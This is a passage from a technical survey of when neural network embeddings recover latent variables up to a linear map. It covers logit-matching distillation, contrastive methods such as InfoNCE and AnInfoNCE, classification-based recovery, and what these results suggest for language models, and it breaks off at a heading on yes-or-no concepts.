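On SUB, the teachers identified the class 91% of the time and the attribute 92% of the time. The KL students were slightly better than their teachers at identifying the class, but they got the attribute right only 6% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. The students trained on logits kept most of the concept information. The joint measure of dissimilarity was about 3,100 for the KL students, 10 for the students trained with absolute differences, and 1.6 for those trained with squared ones.

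In the synthetic problem, the failure looks like the one in the proof. In the teacher, class 1 is next to classes 2 and 6. The same is true in a student trained on absolute logit differences, but in the student trained on KL divergence, other classes are next to class 1.

Nielsen and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions in the SUB students from two to ten. Students trained on logits improved on every measure as they gained dimensions. KL students soon matched their teachers' class accuracy, but their concept accuracy stayed poor at every size.

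These results show that the choice of loss matters a great deal, but they do not cleanly test the theorem about KL divergence. On the synthetic data and SUB, the students trained on logits also reached a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the KL students did. The KL students could therefore have come closer to their teachers, and some of their poor agreement may reflect slow or incomplete training. A cleaner test would compare students with equal KL divergence but different logit distances.

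A drawback of matching logits is that the student also copies the teacher's logits for very unlikely classes, which may be mostly noise. Whether matching is worthwhile depends on whether those logits contain structure that someone wants to keep. It is safest to test a teacher's probe on a student trained with KL divergence before relying on it there, because the student's accuracy doesn't show whether the concept has survived.

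### Language models

Language models seem especially prone to this problem. Cross-entropy training minimises a KL divergence, and after most texts only a few next tokens are plausible. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens whose probabilities must add up to one, so τ cannot exceed about 0.00002. Real models give many tokens far lower probabilities than that. If τ is 10⁻¹⁰, the factor in the KL bound is about 21 trillion.

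Yet independently trained language models often agree closely up to a linear map, at least in their last layers and leading directions. Something besides a small KL divergence must help explain this agreement. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the dynamics of early training may contribute, and cite evidence that models agree more when their data and tasks overlap.

Ambiguous text may also help. The four-group example works because every input has one clear answer. Suppose we add inputs for which y2 and y3 each have probability one half. The first model can represent them with embeddings that point between the two unembeddings. In the second model, those unembeddings point in opposite directions, so no embedding can favour both. At best, that model gives all four outputs a probability of one quarter, giving a KL divergence of 0.69 on each of these inputs, however long the unembeddings are.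 If a tenth of the inputs were like this, the average divergence could not fall below about 0.07. Real text has many contexts with several plausible continuations, and these limit how freely a model can rearrange its clusters. They don't rule out every rearrangement, though. In the example with eight outputs, the swapped pairs were ambiguous and the swap still produced almost no divergence.

It is hard to guess how informative the logit distance would be at this scale. If two models' logits typically differed by 0.1 on each of 50,000 tokens, the squared logit distance would be about 500, while the KL divergence might be only about 0.005. With 768 dimensions, the bound would guarantee a mean canonical correlation of 0.9 only if μ_d were at least 6.5. That is a low threshold for a sum over 50,000 tokens, but a few nearly unused dimensions would be enough to push μ_d below it. Someone with both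 models can compute the canonical correlations directly, so the bound is more useful as a reason to train on logits than as a diagnostic.

Nielsen and colleagues ran no experiments on language models. They leave open whether matching logits would work for distilling large ones, and call for systematic experiments on how the new loss would affect the optimisation of larger models. In a language model, the loss would weight implausible tokens as heavily as plausible ones, so most of it would come from tokens that the student will almost never need to produce.

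## Recovering latent variables with contrastive training

The theorems so far have compared models only with each other. Theorems about recovering latent variables usually assume that an unknown function φ, called the generator, turns n latent variables z = (z1, …, zn) into an observation x = φ(z). For example, if z describes an object in a photograph, φ is the process that produces the pixels from the object. These theorems also assume that φ is invertible, so different values of z always give different observations.

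The embedding, as a function of the latent variables z, is h(z) = f(φ(z)). It recovers the latent variables up to a linear map if h(z) = Az for some invertible matrix A. Research on nonlinear ICA showed that single observations are not enough to guarantee this, even if the latent variables are independent. Contrastive training also uses information about which observations belong together.

### Telling time segments apart

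*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) proposed time-contrastive learning, a method for time series such as recordings of brain activity. It cuts the series into segments and trains a softmax classifier to tell which segment each observation came from. The classifier is used only to make its last hidden layer, f(x), represent whatever changes over time.

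At the optimum, the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones. Let p_t(x) be the density of the observations in segment t, and w_t the classifier's weight vector for that segment. By Bayes' rule, if all the segments are equally long,

f(x)·(w_t − w_1) + constant = log p_t(x) − log p_1(x)

The constant depends on t but not on x. Now suppose that the latent variables are independent and that their distributions change between segments according to

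log p_t(z_i) = λ_i(t) q(z_i) + constant

For instance, if q(z) = −z²/2, then each latent variable is Gaussian with variance 1/λ_i(t), so it fluctuates more in some segments than in others. The density of x equals the density of z times a factor that accounts for how φ stretches space. This factor is the same in every segment, so it cancels:

f(x)·(w_t − w_1) + constant = Σ_i (λ_i(t) − λ_i(1)) q(z_i)

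The generator no longer appears, however complicated it is. Each segment after the first supplies one such equation. If f has n dimensions and n of the equations have linearly independent coefficients on the right, we can solve for the latent terms:

(q(z1), …, q(zn)) = A f(x) + d

Here A is a fixed matrix and d a fixed vector. A must be invertible, because each q(z_i) depends on a different variable and none can be a weighted sum of the others. The argument closely resembles the proof that two models with equal predictions have linearly related embeddings, but uses the true distribution of the data in place of the second model.

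For example, suppose two Gaussian latent variables, z1 and z2, both have variance 1 in segment 1. The variance of z1 falls to 1/2 in segment 2, and the variance of z2 falls to 1/2 in segment 3. The right-hand sides are then −z1²/2 and −z2²/2, so both squares can be recovered. But if the two variances always rose and fell together, every equation would contain only z1² + z2², and the two squares could not be recovered separately, even with unlimited data.

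Even when it succeeds, the method recovers only q(z_i), which here is the square of z_i, so the sign of z_i is lost. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the signs can be recovered in principle but warn that this may be very difficult in practice. They tested the method on simulated series with 20 latent variables. After applying linear ICA to its output, they found that it recovered the q(z_i) better than three alternatives whenever the generator was nonlinear. The results improved with more segments and worsened with more layers in the generator.

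### From time segments to pairs

Generalized contrastive learning replaces the segment label with any auxiliary variable u. The network is trained to distinguish genuine pairs of x and u from shuffled ones. At the optimum, its log-odds that a pair is genuine equal log p(x | u) − log p(x), and the stretching factor cancels again in this difference.

Hyvärinen and colleagues get a finer result than recovery up to a linear map by restricting how the network computes this score. The score is a sum of terms that each depend on u and only one coordinate of the embedding, so differentiating it with respect to two different coordinates gives zero. The same must hold for the true log-odds at every value of u. If the distributions of the latent variables change in enough different ways as u varies, this is possible only when each latent variable depends on a single coordinate. The embedding then recovers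 each latent variable up to a separate invertible function.

What counts as "enough" depends on the first and second derivatives of log p(z_i | u) with respect to z_i. Across all n latent variables, these derivatives form a list of 2n numbers for each u. There must be 2n + 1 values of u for which the differences between these lists span all 2n dimensions. The one-parameter family in time-contrastive learning can't meet this condition, because changing λ_i changes both derivatives in a fixed proportion, so the differences span at most n dimensions. For such families, only the weaker result with a linear mixing holds.

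The auxiliary variable must also contain information that x does not. Suppose that one coordinate of the observation is x1 = z1 + z2, and we use x1 as u. Once u is known, z1 determines z2, which violates the theorem's requirement that they be independent given u.

If u is the previous observation in a time series, it is the other member of a positive pair, as in InfoNCE. The same is true if u is a second, randomly perturbed view of the same item, a case that *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes.

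### Latent variables on a sphere

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved a recovery theorem for InfoNCE itself. They assume that z is a unit vector and that every direction is equally likely, so the latent variables are spread uniformly over a sphere. The positive partner of z has latent variables z̃ drawn from a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a Gaussian wrapped around a sphere:

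p(z̃ | z) = exp(κ z·z̃) / C

A larger κ keeps partners closer together. The constant C is the same for every z because the sphere looks the same from every point.

A single network f encodes both members of the pair and gives all its outputs the same length, r. The logit is f(x)·f(x̃)/τ, where τ is a positive constant called the temperature. The proof has three steps.

**From InfoNCE to a cross-entropy.** The loss for one pair is −h(z)·h(z̃)/τ plus the logarithm of a sum over the true partner and M distractors. As M grows, this sum divided by M approaches the average of exp(h(z)·h(z′)/τ) over all latent values z′. Since z′ is uniform, the average is an integral over the sphere divided by the sphere's area. The integral is exactly the normaliser C_h(z) of the distribution

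q(z̃ | z) = exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ) / C_h(z)

Apart from a constant, the loss becomes the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners, p, and the distribution the network implies, q. If the latent variables were not uniform, the average would weight some parts of the sphere more than others and would not equal the normaliser.

**From the cross-entropy to inner products.** The cross-entropy is lowest when q = p. The network can achieve this if r² = τκ, for example with h(z) = rz. Setting z̃ = z makes both exponents equal to κ, so the two normalisers must also be equal. They cancel for every other pair too, which leaves

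h(z)·h(z̃) = τκ z·z̃

(The paper omits the factor τ here.) Apart from scale, the embedding preserves every inner product between latent vectors.

**From inner products to a rotation.** Let e1, …, en be perpendicular unit vectors along the n latent axes. They are themselves points on the sphere, so the network has an embedding for each. Because h preserves inner products, the vectors h(e1), …, h(en) are also perpendicular, and each has length r. The inner product of h(z) with h(e_i) is r²z_i, so

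h(z) = z1 h(e1) + … + zn h(en)

This is a linear function of z whose matrix is r times an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). Zimmermann and colleagues prove this step using derivatives instead, so they require h to be differentiable.

### Why a rotation here and a linear map elsewhere

In a language model, the unembeddings can compensate for any invertible matrix A applied to the embeddings. Here the same network f produces both vectors in the inner product. Replacing f by Af changes the logit to f(x)·(AᵀA f(x̃))/τ, which equals the old logit for every pair only if AᵀA is the identity, meaning A is orthogonal. If two separate networks encoded x and x̃, with no restriction on the lengths of their outputs, the representations would be determined only up to an invertible linear map. The same is true of time-contrastive learning, because the segments' weight vectors can compensate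 for A.

Zimmermann and colleagues also cover latent variables that fill a box or another convex region. They assume that a partner's probability falls exponentially with its distance from z, and replace the inner product in the loss with minus the same distance. The best embedding is then a linear map of the latent variables plus a shift. The choice of distance can restrict this map further. Rotations preserve Euclidean distance but can change a sum of absolute differences. Rotating the points (0, 0) and (1, 0) by 45°, for example, raises the sum from 1 to 1.41. With this sum as the distance, the best embedding recovers the latent variables up to order, sign and scale. However, the loss has to use the distance that governs the real pairs, which someone with only the observations may have no way of knowing.

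### How well recovery works in practice

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem with ten simulated latent variables and a random neural network as the generator. When every assumption held, a linear map from the embeddings to the true latent variables had an R² of 99.4%, compared with 67% for one from the raw observations. Replacing the von Mises-Fisher distribution with a normal or Laplace distribution left R² at about 99.9%. R² was between 98.1% and 99.0% when the latent variables were not uniform, or not confined to a sphere or box. Recovery failed when the latent variables overall were more tightly clustered than the positive partners of a given point, because positive partners then look no different from distractors.

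They also rendered 250,000 images of a three-dimensional object. Ten latent variables controlled the object's position and rotation, the colours of the object and ground, and a spotlight. Together, the possible values of these variables formed a box. The table gives R² on test images and the average correlation between single embedding coordinates and the latent variables they match best.

| How partners differ | Embedding space | R² | Correlation for single variables |
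|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (assumptions hold) | Box | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Laplace | Box | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Normal | Unbounded | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Normal | Sphere | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| Standard image augmentations | Sphere | 45.5% | 46.3% |

In the unbounded space, R² hardly changes, but most individual coordinates no longer match individual latent variables, which shows the linear ambiguity. Results on the sphere are poor because it contains no straight lines, so no map can place a box on it and preserve distances. Unfortunately, the last row is the closest to ordinary practice. Most contrastive image models normalise their embeddings to a sphere and make positive pairs with augmentations, random changes such as cropping, blurring and altering the colours.

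### When some latent variables change more than others

Augmentations change some properties of an image much more than others. Cropping can move an object to the edge of the picture or remove most of it, while a slight blur only softens its outline. Neither is meant to change a dog into a cat. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in *InfoNCE*, model this by giving each latent variable its own weight Λ_i:

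p(z⁺ | z) is proportional to exp(−Σ_i Λ_i (z⁺_i − z_i)²)

A large weight means the variable barely changes between partners. If all the weights are equal, the distribution is von Mises-Fisher again, because the squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their inner product.

Their loss, AnInfoNCE, replaces the inner product with a negative weighted squared distance between embeddings, and learns the weights during training. They prove that the best encoder recovers the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection that mixes only variables with equal weights. Unequal changes between partners therefore help separate the variables, provided the loss allows for them. For example, if colour varies more than position between partners, the embedding cannot mix the two.

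Ordinary InfoNCE doesn't account for some latent variables changing more than others between partners. In simulations with ten latent variables, five of which changed more than the rest, its R² for those five was about zero, while AnInfoNCE recovered all ten. In another test, a generative model trained on handwritten digits turned ten latent variables into images. With a different weight for each variable, ranging from 5 to 50, AnInfoNCE had an R² of 99.7% and InfoNCE had 77.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues found InfoNCE robust in simulations that changed the shape of the distributions, but partners in those simulations still differed by the same typical amount in every latent variable.

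Nobody knows the latent variables behind real photographs, so Rusak and colleagues measured how well a linear classifier could tell from an image's embedding which augmentations the image had undergone. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset and loss | Class accuracy | Average accuracy for augmentations |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
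| ImageNet, InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet, AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |

AnInfoNCE retained more information about brightness, contrast and colour but made the embeddings worse for classifying objects. Engineers usually train contrastive image models with a few extra layers before the loss, then discard those layers after training. The table shows results from the layer just before the extra ones. Accuracy fell more at the final layer, which is the one the theorem describes, dropping from 57.7% to 26.7% for ImageNet classes.

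Rusak and colleagues attribute AnInfoNCE's lower class accuracy to the augmentations. They trained models with both losses on rendered images of seven classes of object, making partners either with augmentations or by changing the latent variables directly. AnInfoNCE reduced class accuracy from 100% to 84% with augmentations, but both losses scored 100% with direct changes. The augmented partners may not follow the assumed distribution at all. In a test on handwritten digits, the partners' latent variables sometimes formed two separate clusters, which no choice of weights can describe.

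Direct changes did not make recovery linear either. On the rendered images, AnInfoNCE reached an R² of only 0.38 with a linear map but 0.94 with a nonlinear one. The embeddings contained most of the information about the latent variables, but a linear probe would have missed much of it.

### When augmentations erase latent variables

Some augmentations randomise a property so thoroughly that it doesn't help match partners. Rusak and colleagues discuss a 2021 theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues, who divide the latent variables into "content", which is identical in both partners, and "style", which changes. The theorem guarantees recovery only of the content, and only as a block, which means that the embedding determines all the content variables together but may mix them nonlinearly.

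The choice of pairs therefore affects whether a researcher should expect to find a direction for English. If a contrastive text model learns to match sentences with their translations, language is style, and a network that ignores it will match partners more easily. If the pairs are neighbouring passages from the same document, language is content, and the embedding should keep it, though not necessarily along a straight line.

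### When partners share a latent variable

A latent variable that never changes between partners can also prevent linear recovery of all the others. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) require that the partner of almost any given point has a positive probability of falling in any region of the latent space that itself has positive probability. They call this the "diversity condition", but "condition on positive pairs" is a clearer name because it concerns how partners are sampled, not the span of the embeddings. The von Mises-Fisher distribution meets this condition because its density is positive everywhere on the sphere. For this distribution, Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove recovery up to a rotation or reflection without assuming that h is differentiable.

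Zaliaduonis and colleagues divide the latent vector into a part u that partners share and a part v that can change. They prove that a rotation is then no longer optimal, because shrinking v slightly and rescaling the vector to unit length lowers the loss. For example, the partners (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) share their first coordinate and have an inner product of 0.36. Multiplying the other coordinates by 0.9 and rescaling raises it to 0.41, so the partners are easier to match. The shrinking also makes the embeddings slightly less evenly spread, which raises the loss, but for small changes this increase is much smaller than the reduction from better matching.

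The network can lower the loss further by ignoring v, because partners then have identical embeddings, which is the best possible match. To keep the embeddings spread out, the network can map u to a long curve that winds over the whole sphere. Such an embedding is far from a linear function of u.

Experiments suggest that trained networks do something like this. Zaliaduonis and colleagues tested five generators, using latent vectors on a sphere in three dimensions and keeping the first coordinate the same in both partners of each pair. The table gives R² for a linear map between the embeddings and the latent variables.

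| Generator | Partners cover the sphere | First coordinate fixed | Fixed, adapted loss | Fixed, specialised encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (x = z) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Random neural network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | |
| Rotations in patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

A general-purpose network trained with InfoNCE failed to recover the latent variables even when the observations were the latent variables themselves. Poor optimisation does not explain this failure. With the roughly 2,000 candidates and temperature of 0.3 used in this experiment, the lowest loss any encoder can reach is about 5.70. For the linear generator, the general-purpose network reached 5.71, while the specialised encoder recovered the latent variables despite having a higher loss of 6.04.

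The adapted loss draws its distractors from points that share the anchor's fixed coordinate. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that every rotation then minimises the loss, though other maps can minimise it too. The fixed coordinate no longer helps distinguish partners from distractors, so a network can drop it. Recovering only the other two coordinates would give an R² of about 0.67, close to the observed scores. The method also requires knowing which latent variables are fixed, and Zaliaduonis and colleagues present it mainly as a theoretical diagnostic.

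The specialised encoders did much better with the ordinary loss because their architecture mirrors the inverse of the generator. For the linear generator, the encoder was a linear map followed by normalisation, so it could not produce a winding curve. This encoder did worse with the fully adapted loss, with an R² of only 0.68. The experiment shows that a suitable architecture can make up for poor pairs, but designing one this way requires knowing the form of the generator in advance.

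Holding even a small share of the latent variables fixed can ruin recovery. With ten latent variables and a linear generator, fixing one reduced R² from 0.97 to 0.02. Ordinary InfoNCE can fail even when the condition on positive pairs is met. In simulations by Rusak and colleagues, positive partners could fall anywhere on the sphere, but InfoNCE still failed to recover the latent variables that changed most.

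Zaliaduonis and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in photographs by training three kinds of network on CIFAR-10. A convolutional network, whose design suits the spatial structure of images, classified them most accurately, followed by a vision transformer and then a general-purpose network. The gap between the convolutional and general-purpose networks was much wider without cropping than with the full set of augmentations. This fits the idea that architecture matters more when the pairs vary less, but it is weak evidence about latent variables because there are many other reasons convolutional networks could classify photographs better.

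## Recovering latent variables with classification

Training a classifier requires labels but not pairs of related observations. Reizinger and colleagues (released 2024, published at ICLR 2025) proved that ordinary cross-entropy classification can also recover latent variables up to a linear map. The proof is short because their model of how the data are generated has the same mathematical form as the classifier.

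### Latent variables clustered around classes

Suppose that each class c has a unit vector v_c in the latent space, and that observations from the class have latent variables z scattered around it. Reizinger and colleagues use the von Mises-Fisher distribution, which also appears in the theorem about InfoNCE on a sphere:

p(z | c) = exp(α v_c·z) / C

A larger α makes the clusters tighter, and C is again a constant. The generator φ then turns z into the observation x.

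If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true probability of each class:

p(c | x) = exp(α v_c·z) / Σ_c′ exp(α v_c′·z)

This is a softmax model with embedding z and unembeddings αv_c. The process that produced the data can therefore be one of the two models in the theorem about models with equal predictions.

Now train a classifier with embedding f(x) and weight vectors g(c). At the lowest possible loss, its class probabilities equal the true ones, and so do its log ratios between any class c and a reference class c0:

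f(x)·(g(c) − g(c0)) = α z·(v_c − v_c0)

If z and f(x) both have d entries, we can stack these equations for d classes whose differences v_c − v_c0 are linearly independent. With those differences as the columns of V, and the matching g(c) − g(c0) as the columns of L, this gives

Lᵀ f(x) = α Vᵀ z

L is invertible because, as before, the diversity of one model implies that of the other. So f(x) = αL⁻ᵀVᵀz, which is a linear function of the latent variables, however complicated the generator is.

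Reizinger and colleagues conclude that solving an "(almost) arbitrary" classification task is enough to recover the latent variables. The "almost" is a large qualification, because the class vectors must meet the diversity condition, which requires at least d + 1 classes. If someone labelled images by flipping coins, the true class probabilities would be the same for every image, so the best classifier could give all images the same embedding.

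The proof only requires the log ratios to be linear in z, so it allows more than one cluster shape. Gaussian clusters with the same covariance also meet this requirement, since the squared terms in z cancel. If one class is more common than another, or more tightly clustered on the sphere, the log ratio gains a constant, which a bias in the final layer can absorb. But if Gaussian classes have different covariances, squared terms remain and the log ratios are no longer linear in z.

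### When every example is its own class

Reizinger and colleagues first proved their result for DIET ("Datum IndEx as its Target"), a method from *Occam's Razor for Self Supervised Learning* (2024) that uses no human labels. DIET numbers the training examples and trains a classifier to predict each example's number. With 50,000 images there are 50,000 classes, and random augmentations supply many versions of each image.

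The theorem assumes that every example belongs to a hidden cluster, and that the augmented versions of an example are spread over the whole cluster. Two examples i and j from the same cluster are then equally probable given any observation x, so f(x)·(g(i) − g(j)) = 0 for every x. If the embeddings span the space, g(i) must equal g(j). The network therefore learns the clusters without cluster labels, giving all the examples in a cluster the same weight vector. Since those examples always get equal probabilities, each example in a cluster of ten gets at most one tenth.

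That assumption about augmentations is implausible for photographs, because crops of one picture of a dog resemble each other much more than they resemble crops of another dog. But linear recovery doesn't depend on the assumption, since the theorem also allows clusters with a single example. We then lose the shared weight vectors but keep the linear map, as long as the augmented versions of each image still follow the assumed distribution.

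When neither the embeddings nor the weight vectors have fixed lengths, classification recovers the latent variables up to a linear map. If the weight vectors are forced to have length 1, that map must be a rotation or reflection with uniform scaling. Any other map would lengthen some class vectors and shorten others, provided there are enough of them and they are well spread out.

DIET's theorem also describes the vectors that people go on to use, because DIET has a single linear layer on top of the embedding. The contrastive theorems instead describe a final layer that engineers usually discard. In *Occam's Razor for SSL*, Gan, Reizinger and colleagues (2025) found DIET competitive with the best self-supervised methods on small datasets. They also found that its embeddings had higher rank than those of SimCLR and VICReg on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They take this as a sign that DIET captures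 more latent information, although a high rank does not show that the information is encoded linearly.

### Five methods, one loss

Reizinger and colleagues arrange five training methods in a hierarchy, deriving the more specialised methods from the more general ones by adding assumptions.

| Method | What the network classifies | Assumption about the latent variables | Recovery up to |
|---|---|---|---|
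| Generalized contrastive learning | Whether x and u belong together | Independent given u | A separate invertible function for each variable |
| Time-contrastive learning | The time segment | Independent, with one changing parameter each | A linear map, after a fixed function of each variable |
| InfoNCE | The true partner among distractors | Von Mises-Fisher around the partner | A rotation or reflection |
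| DIET | The number of the example | Von Mises-Fisher around a cluster vector | A linear map |
| Supervised classification | The class label | Von Mises-Fisher around a class vector | A linear map |

All five methods minimise a cross-entropy, so at the optimum the network's logits equal log ratios of the true probabilities. The generator cancels in these ratios, as it did in time-contrastive learning, and the assumption in the third column makes the remaining expression simple enough to solve. The tree is therefore a good guide to why these methods can work, but its explanation depends mostly on assumptions about unobserved variables.

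### Experiments on simulated data and images

Reizinger and colleagues tested DIET on simulated data with known latent variables. The first row of the table shows the basic setting, with 1,000 training examples, five latent variables, 100 clusters and α = 10. Each other row changes one thing. The scores are R² for linear maps from the embeddings to the latent variables and from the weight vectors to the cluster vectors, with no restriction on the lengths of the weight vectors.

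| Setting | Latent variables | Cluster vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 examples | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 10 latent variables | 93.0% | 99.6% |
| 20 latent variables | 81.9% | 99.7% |
| 10 clusters | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 clusters | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| α = 50 | 72.5% | 75.5% |
| Laplace clusters | 85.4% | 99.5% |
| Normal clusters | 98.6% | 99.6% |

The clusters in the last two rows violate the assumption about cluster shape. Normal clusters barely worsen the fit, as expected from the algebra, while Laplace clusters produce log ratios with kinks and a worse fit. The decline with 20 latent variables is presumably due to a failure of training or a shortage of data, since 100 clusters are still plenty for the theorem to apply.

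Tight clusters reduced recovery the most. With α = 50, a log ratio can be as large as 100. The loss barely depends on such extreme ratios, so training may not get them right, though this explanation is only a guess. But tight clusters don't always prevent recovery. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, trained classifiers on ordinary labels with α = 150, five latent variables and 100 classes, and found almost perfect linear recovery.

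For images, Reizinger and colleagues used DisLib, a benchmark whose images have known factors of variation and include real photographs of a robot arm holding an object. Networks trained on simple classification tasks recovered the factors up to a linear map. The factors behind ImageNet photographs are unknown, so they used human annotations of properties such as pose, background and lighting as proxies, and found that linear probes could decode these properties from trained classifiers.

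The ImageNet result is weaker evidence for the theorem than the simulations. A linear probe on a vector with hundreds of entries can often decode a yes-or-no property even if the embedding is a strongly nonlinear function of the latent variables. Successful decoding shows that a linear probe can recover the property, which may be enough for someone who only wants to probe the embedding.

### How many dimensions are enough

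The proof above gave the embedding exactly as many dimensions as there are latent variables. Zhou and Klindt drop this requirement, and they also drop the sphere and the clusters. They assume only that the labels are log-linear in the latent variables:

p(y | z) = exp(w(y)·z) / Σ_y′ exp(w(y′)·z)

This can describe a person who thinks of a digit and then draws it, so that the label comes first, or an annotator who looks at a photograph and then labels it. Let r be the number of dimensions that the differences w(y) − w(y0) span. The labels depend on the latent variables only through r weighted sums of them, however many latent variables there are.

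As before, let h(z) = f(φ(z)) be the embedding as a function of the latent variables. Zhou and Klindt prove that if the embedding has d ≥ r dimensions, every encoder that reaches the minimum loss has the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z)

where A is a matrix of rank r, and ν(z) is a part of the embedding that has no effect on the predictions and can therefore be any function. (The theorem also states that the classifier's weight matrix times A equals the matrix of the true w(y), which is correct only after centring the rows of both.) If the labels depend on the shape of an object but not on its colour, A keeps the shape and ignores the colour. The colour may be missing from the embedding, or it may appear in ν(z) in some tangled form.

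In the simulations at full capacity, linear recovery remained accurate when the data departed from the assumptions. R² was 0.995 in the reference setting. Giving the classes very different spreads lowered it to 0.960, and adding a bias to the final layer then raised it to 0.990.

If d < r, the embedding is too small to match the true probabilities. Zhou and Klindt prove that the best encoder's output is then generically a nonlinear function of the latent variables, so it does not keep only the d most useful weighted sums of them, as principal component analysis would.

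The proof starts from the fact that a flexible encoder can choose the embedding of each input separately. At the optimum, no small change to any single embedding can lower the loss, and this requires

Σ_y q(y | z) g(y) = Σ_y p(y | z) g(y)

where q is the model's prediction. In words, the average unembedding must be the same under the predicted and the true probabilities. Now suppose that the best encoder is linear. With d < r, it must send a whole line of latent vectors, or more, to zero. The model then predicts a uniform distribution all along that line, so the left side stays constant, while the true probabilities on the right keep changing. Apart from degenerate cases, the two sides can agree only if all the unembeddings are equal. But then the model always predicts a uniform distribution, and even a slightly informative linear encoder would beat it.

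One example has two latent variables, three classes with w(y1) = (1, 0), w(y2) = (0, 1) and w(y3) = (−1, −1), and a one-dimensional embedding with unembeddings 1, 0 and −1 for those classes. At z = (0, 3), the true class probabilities are about 0.05, 0.95 and 0.002, and the lowest-loss embedding is about 0.07. At z = (0, −3), the probabilities are about 0.05, 0.002 and 0.95, and the lowest-loss embedding is about −2.4. A linear encoder would give these opposite points opposite embeddings, so the lowest-loss encoder is not linear in z.

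Zhou and Klindt tested the threshold with r = 8 and 64 classes, for embeddings of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 dimensions. They compared a linear encoder with a small neural network, using three distributions of latent variables and ten random starts for each setting. With 2, 4 or 6 dimensions, the neural network always reached a lower KL divergence from the true probabilities, and the gap shrank as the dimension approached 8. With 8 or 10 dimensions, both encoders' divergence was close to zero.

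One of the three distributions put the latent variables on a sphere, which the theorem about small embeddings does not cover, and the result was the same. However, both encoders received the latent variables as input, so the experiment did not test whether a network can undo a generator. It also measured only the loss. A nonlinear encoder with a slightly lower loss than the other encoder might still be nearly linear, in which case a probe would work almost as well as it would above the threshold.

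### What the threshold suggests about language models

The number of concepts that people write about surely exceeds the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that a linear identifiability theorem with as many latent variables as dimensions excludes this case. Zhou and Klindt's threshold is more forgiving, because it counts the weighted sums that affect the labels and not the concepts themselves. A million concepts could influence the next token through 500 such sums, and an embedding of 768 dimensions would then be linear in them. (Zhou and Klindt separately study when the concepts can be recovered from the sums, if only a few are active at once.)

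For text, r is the effective complexity of the true probabilities, measured as the rank of their table of log ratios. This rank could be as high as 50,256 for GPT-2's vocabulary, while the rank of the model's table is at most 768. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. According to *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), several studies have found that it partly restricts what models can express in practice.

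*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) gives a more encouraging estimate. It measured how often each next token followed a sample of contexts in the training data, then looked for the best approximation to these frequencies using logits of rank 2,560, the width of a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The approximation fitted the frequencies better than the trained model did, so width was not the model's main limitation on that sample. But contexts that recur often enough to have measurable frequencies are probably simpler than most. The comparison also used total variation distance, which gives little weight to rare tokens, although the rank depends on the log ratios of rare tokens as much as on those of common ones.

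Accurate prediction of the most likely token is only weak evidence that a model has enough dimensions. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) points out that two dimensions are enough to give the right token the right probability, to any precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. One can place the unembeddings around a circle, so that each token has the highest logit when the model's representation points in its direction.

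Even if r exceeds d, language models may still represent concepts linearly. The theorem for small embeddings requires the latent variables to fill an open region, in which each can change slightly while the others stay fixed. Many concepts in text are closer to yes-or-no, such as whether a sentence is in English, and most concepts are absent from any given sentence. Latent vectors with mostly zero entries do not fill a region, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The standard toy model of superposition, which *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses, doesn't settle the question either. It packs many sparse features into fewer dimensions, but its encoder is linear by design, so it can't show whether a nonlinear encoder would do better.

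The theorem for large embeddings does allow yes-or-no variables, so its doubtful assumption is that the labels are log-linear. This assumption implies that each latent variable shifts the log ratio of two tokens by a fixed amount, whatever the values of the other variables. For example, the tokens "chat" and "table" are words in both English and French. If a text is about cats, "chat" becomes more likely in French, where it means "cat", but not in English, so the effect of the topic depends on the language, contrary to the assumption.

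One can repair the assumption by adding a latent variable that equals 1 only for French texts about cats. If the embedding has enough dimensions, the optimum is then linear in language, topic and this third variable. A linear probe for English still works, because it can ignore the other two variables. But the displacement from English to French is no longer a single vector, because it differs between texts about cats and other texts. The number of combinations also grows quickly, to more than a million for twenty yes-or-no concepts, and each one that affects the next token in its own way adds to r.

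## Recovering concepts from next-token prediction

Zhou and Klindt assume that latent variables act linearly on the log ratios of labels, which is doubtful for text. Two other papers start from a model of how concepts produce text and try to derive linearity from it. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses yes-or-no concepts and relies partly on how gradient descent behaves. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) allows concepts with any finite number of values and relies only on the fact that a perfectly trained model predicts the true probabilities.

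### Yes-or-no concepts

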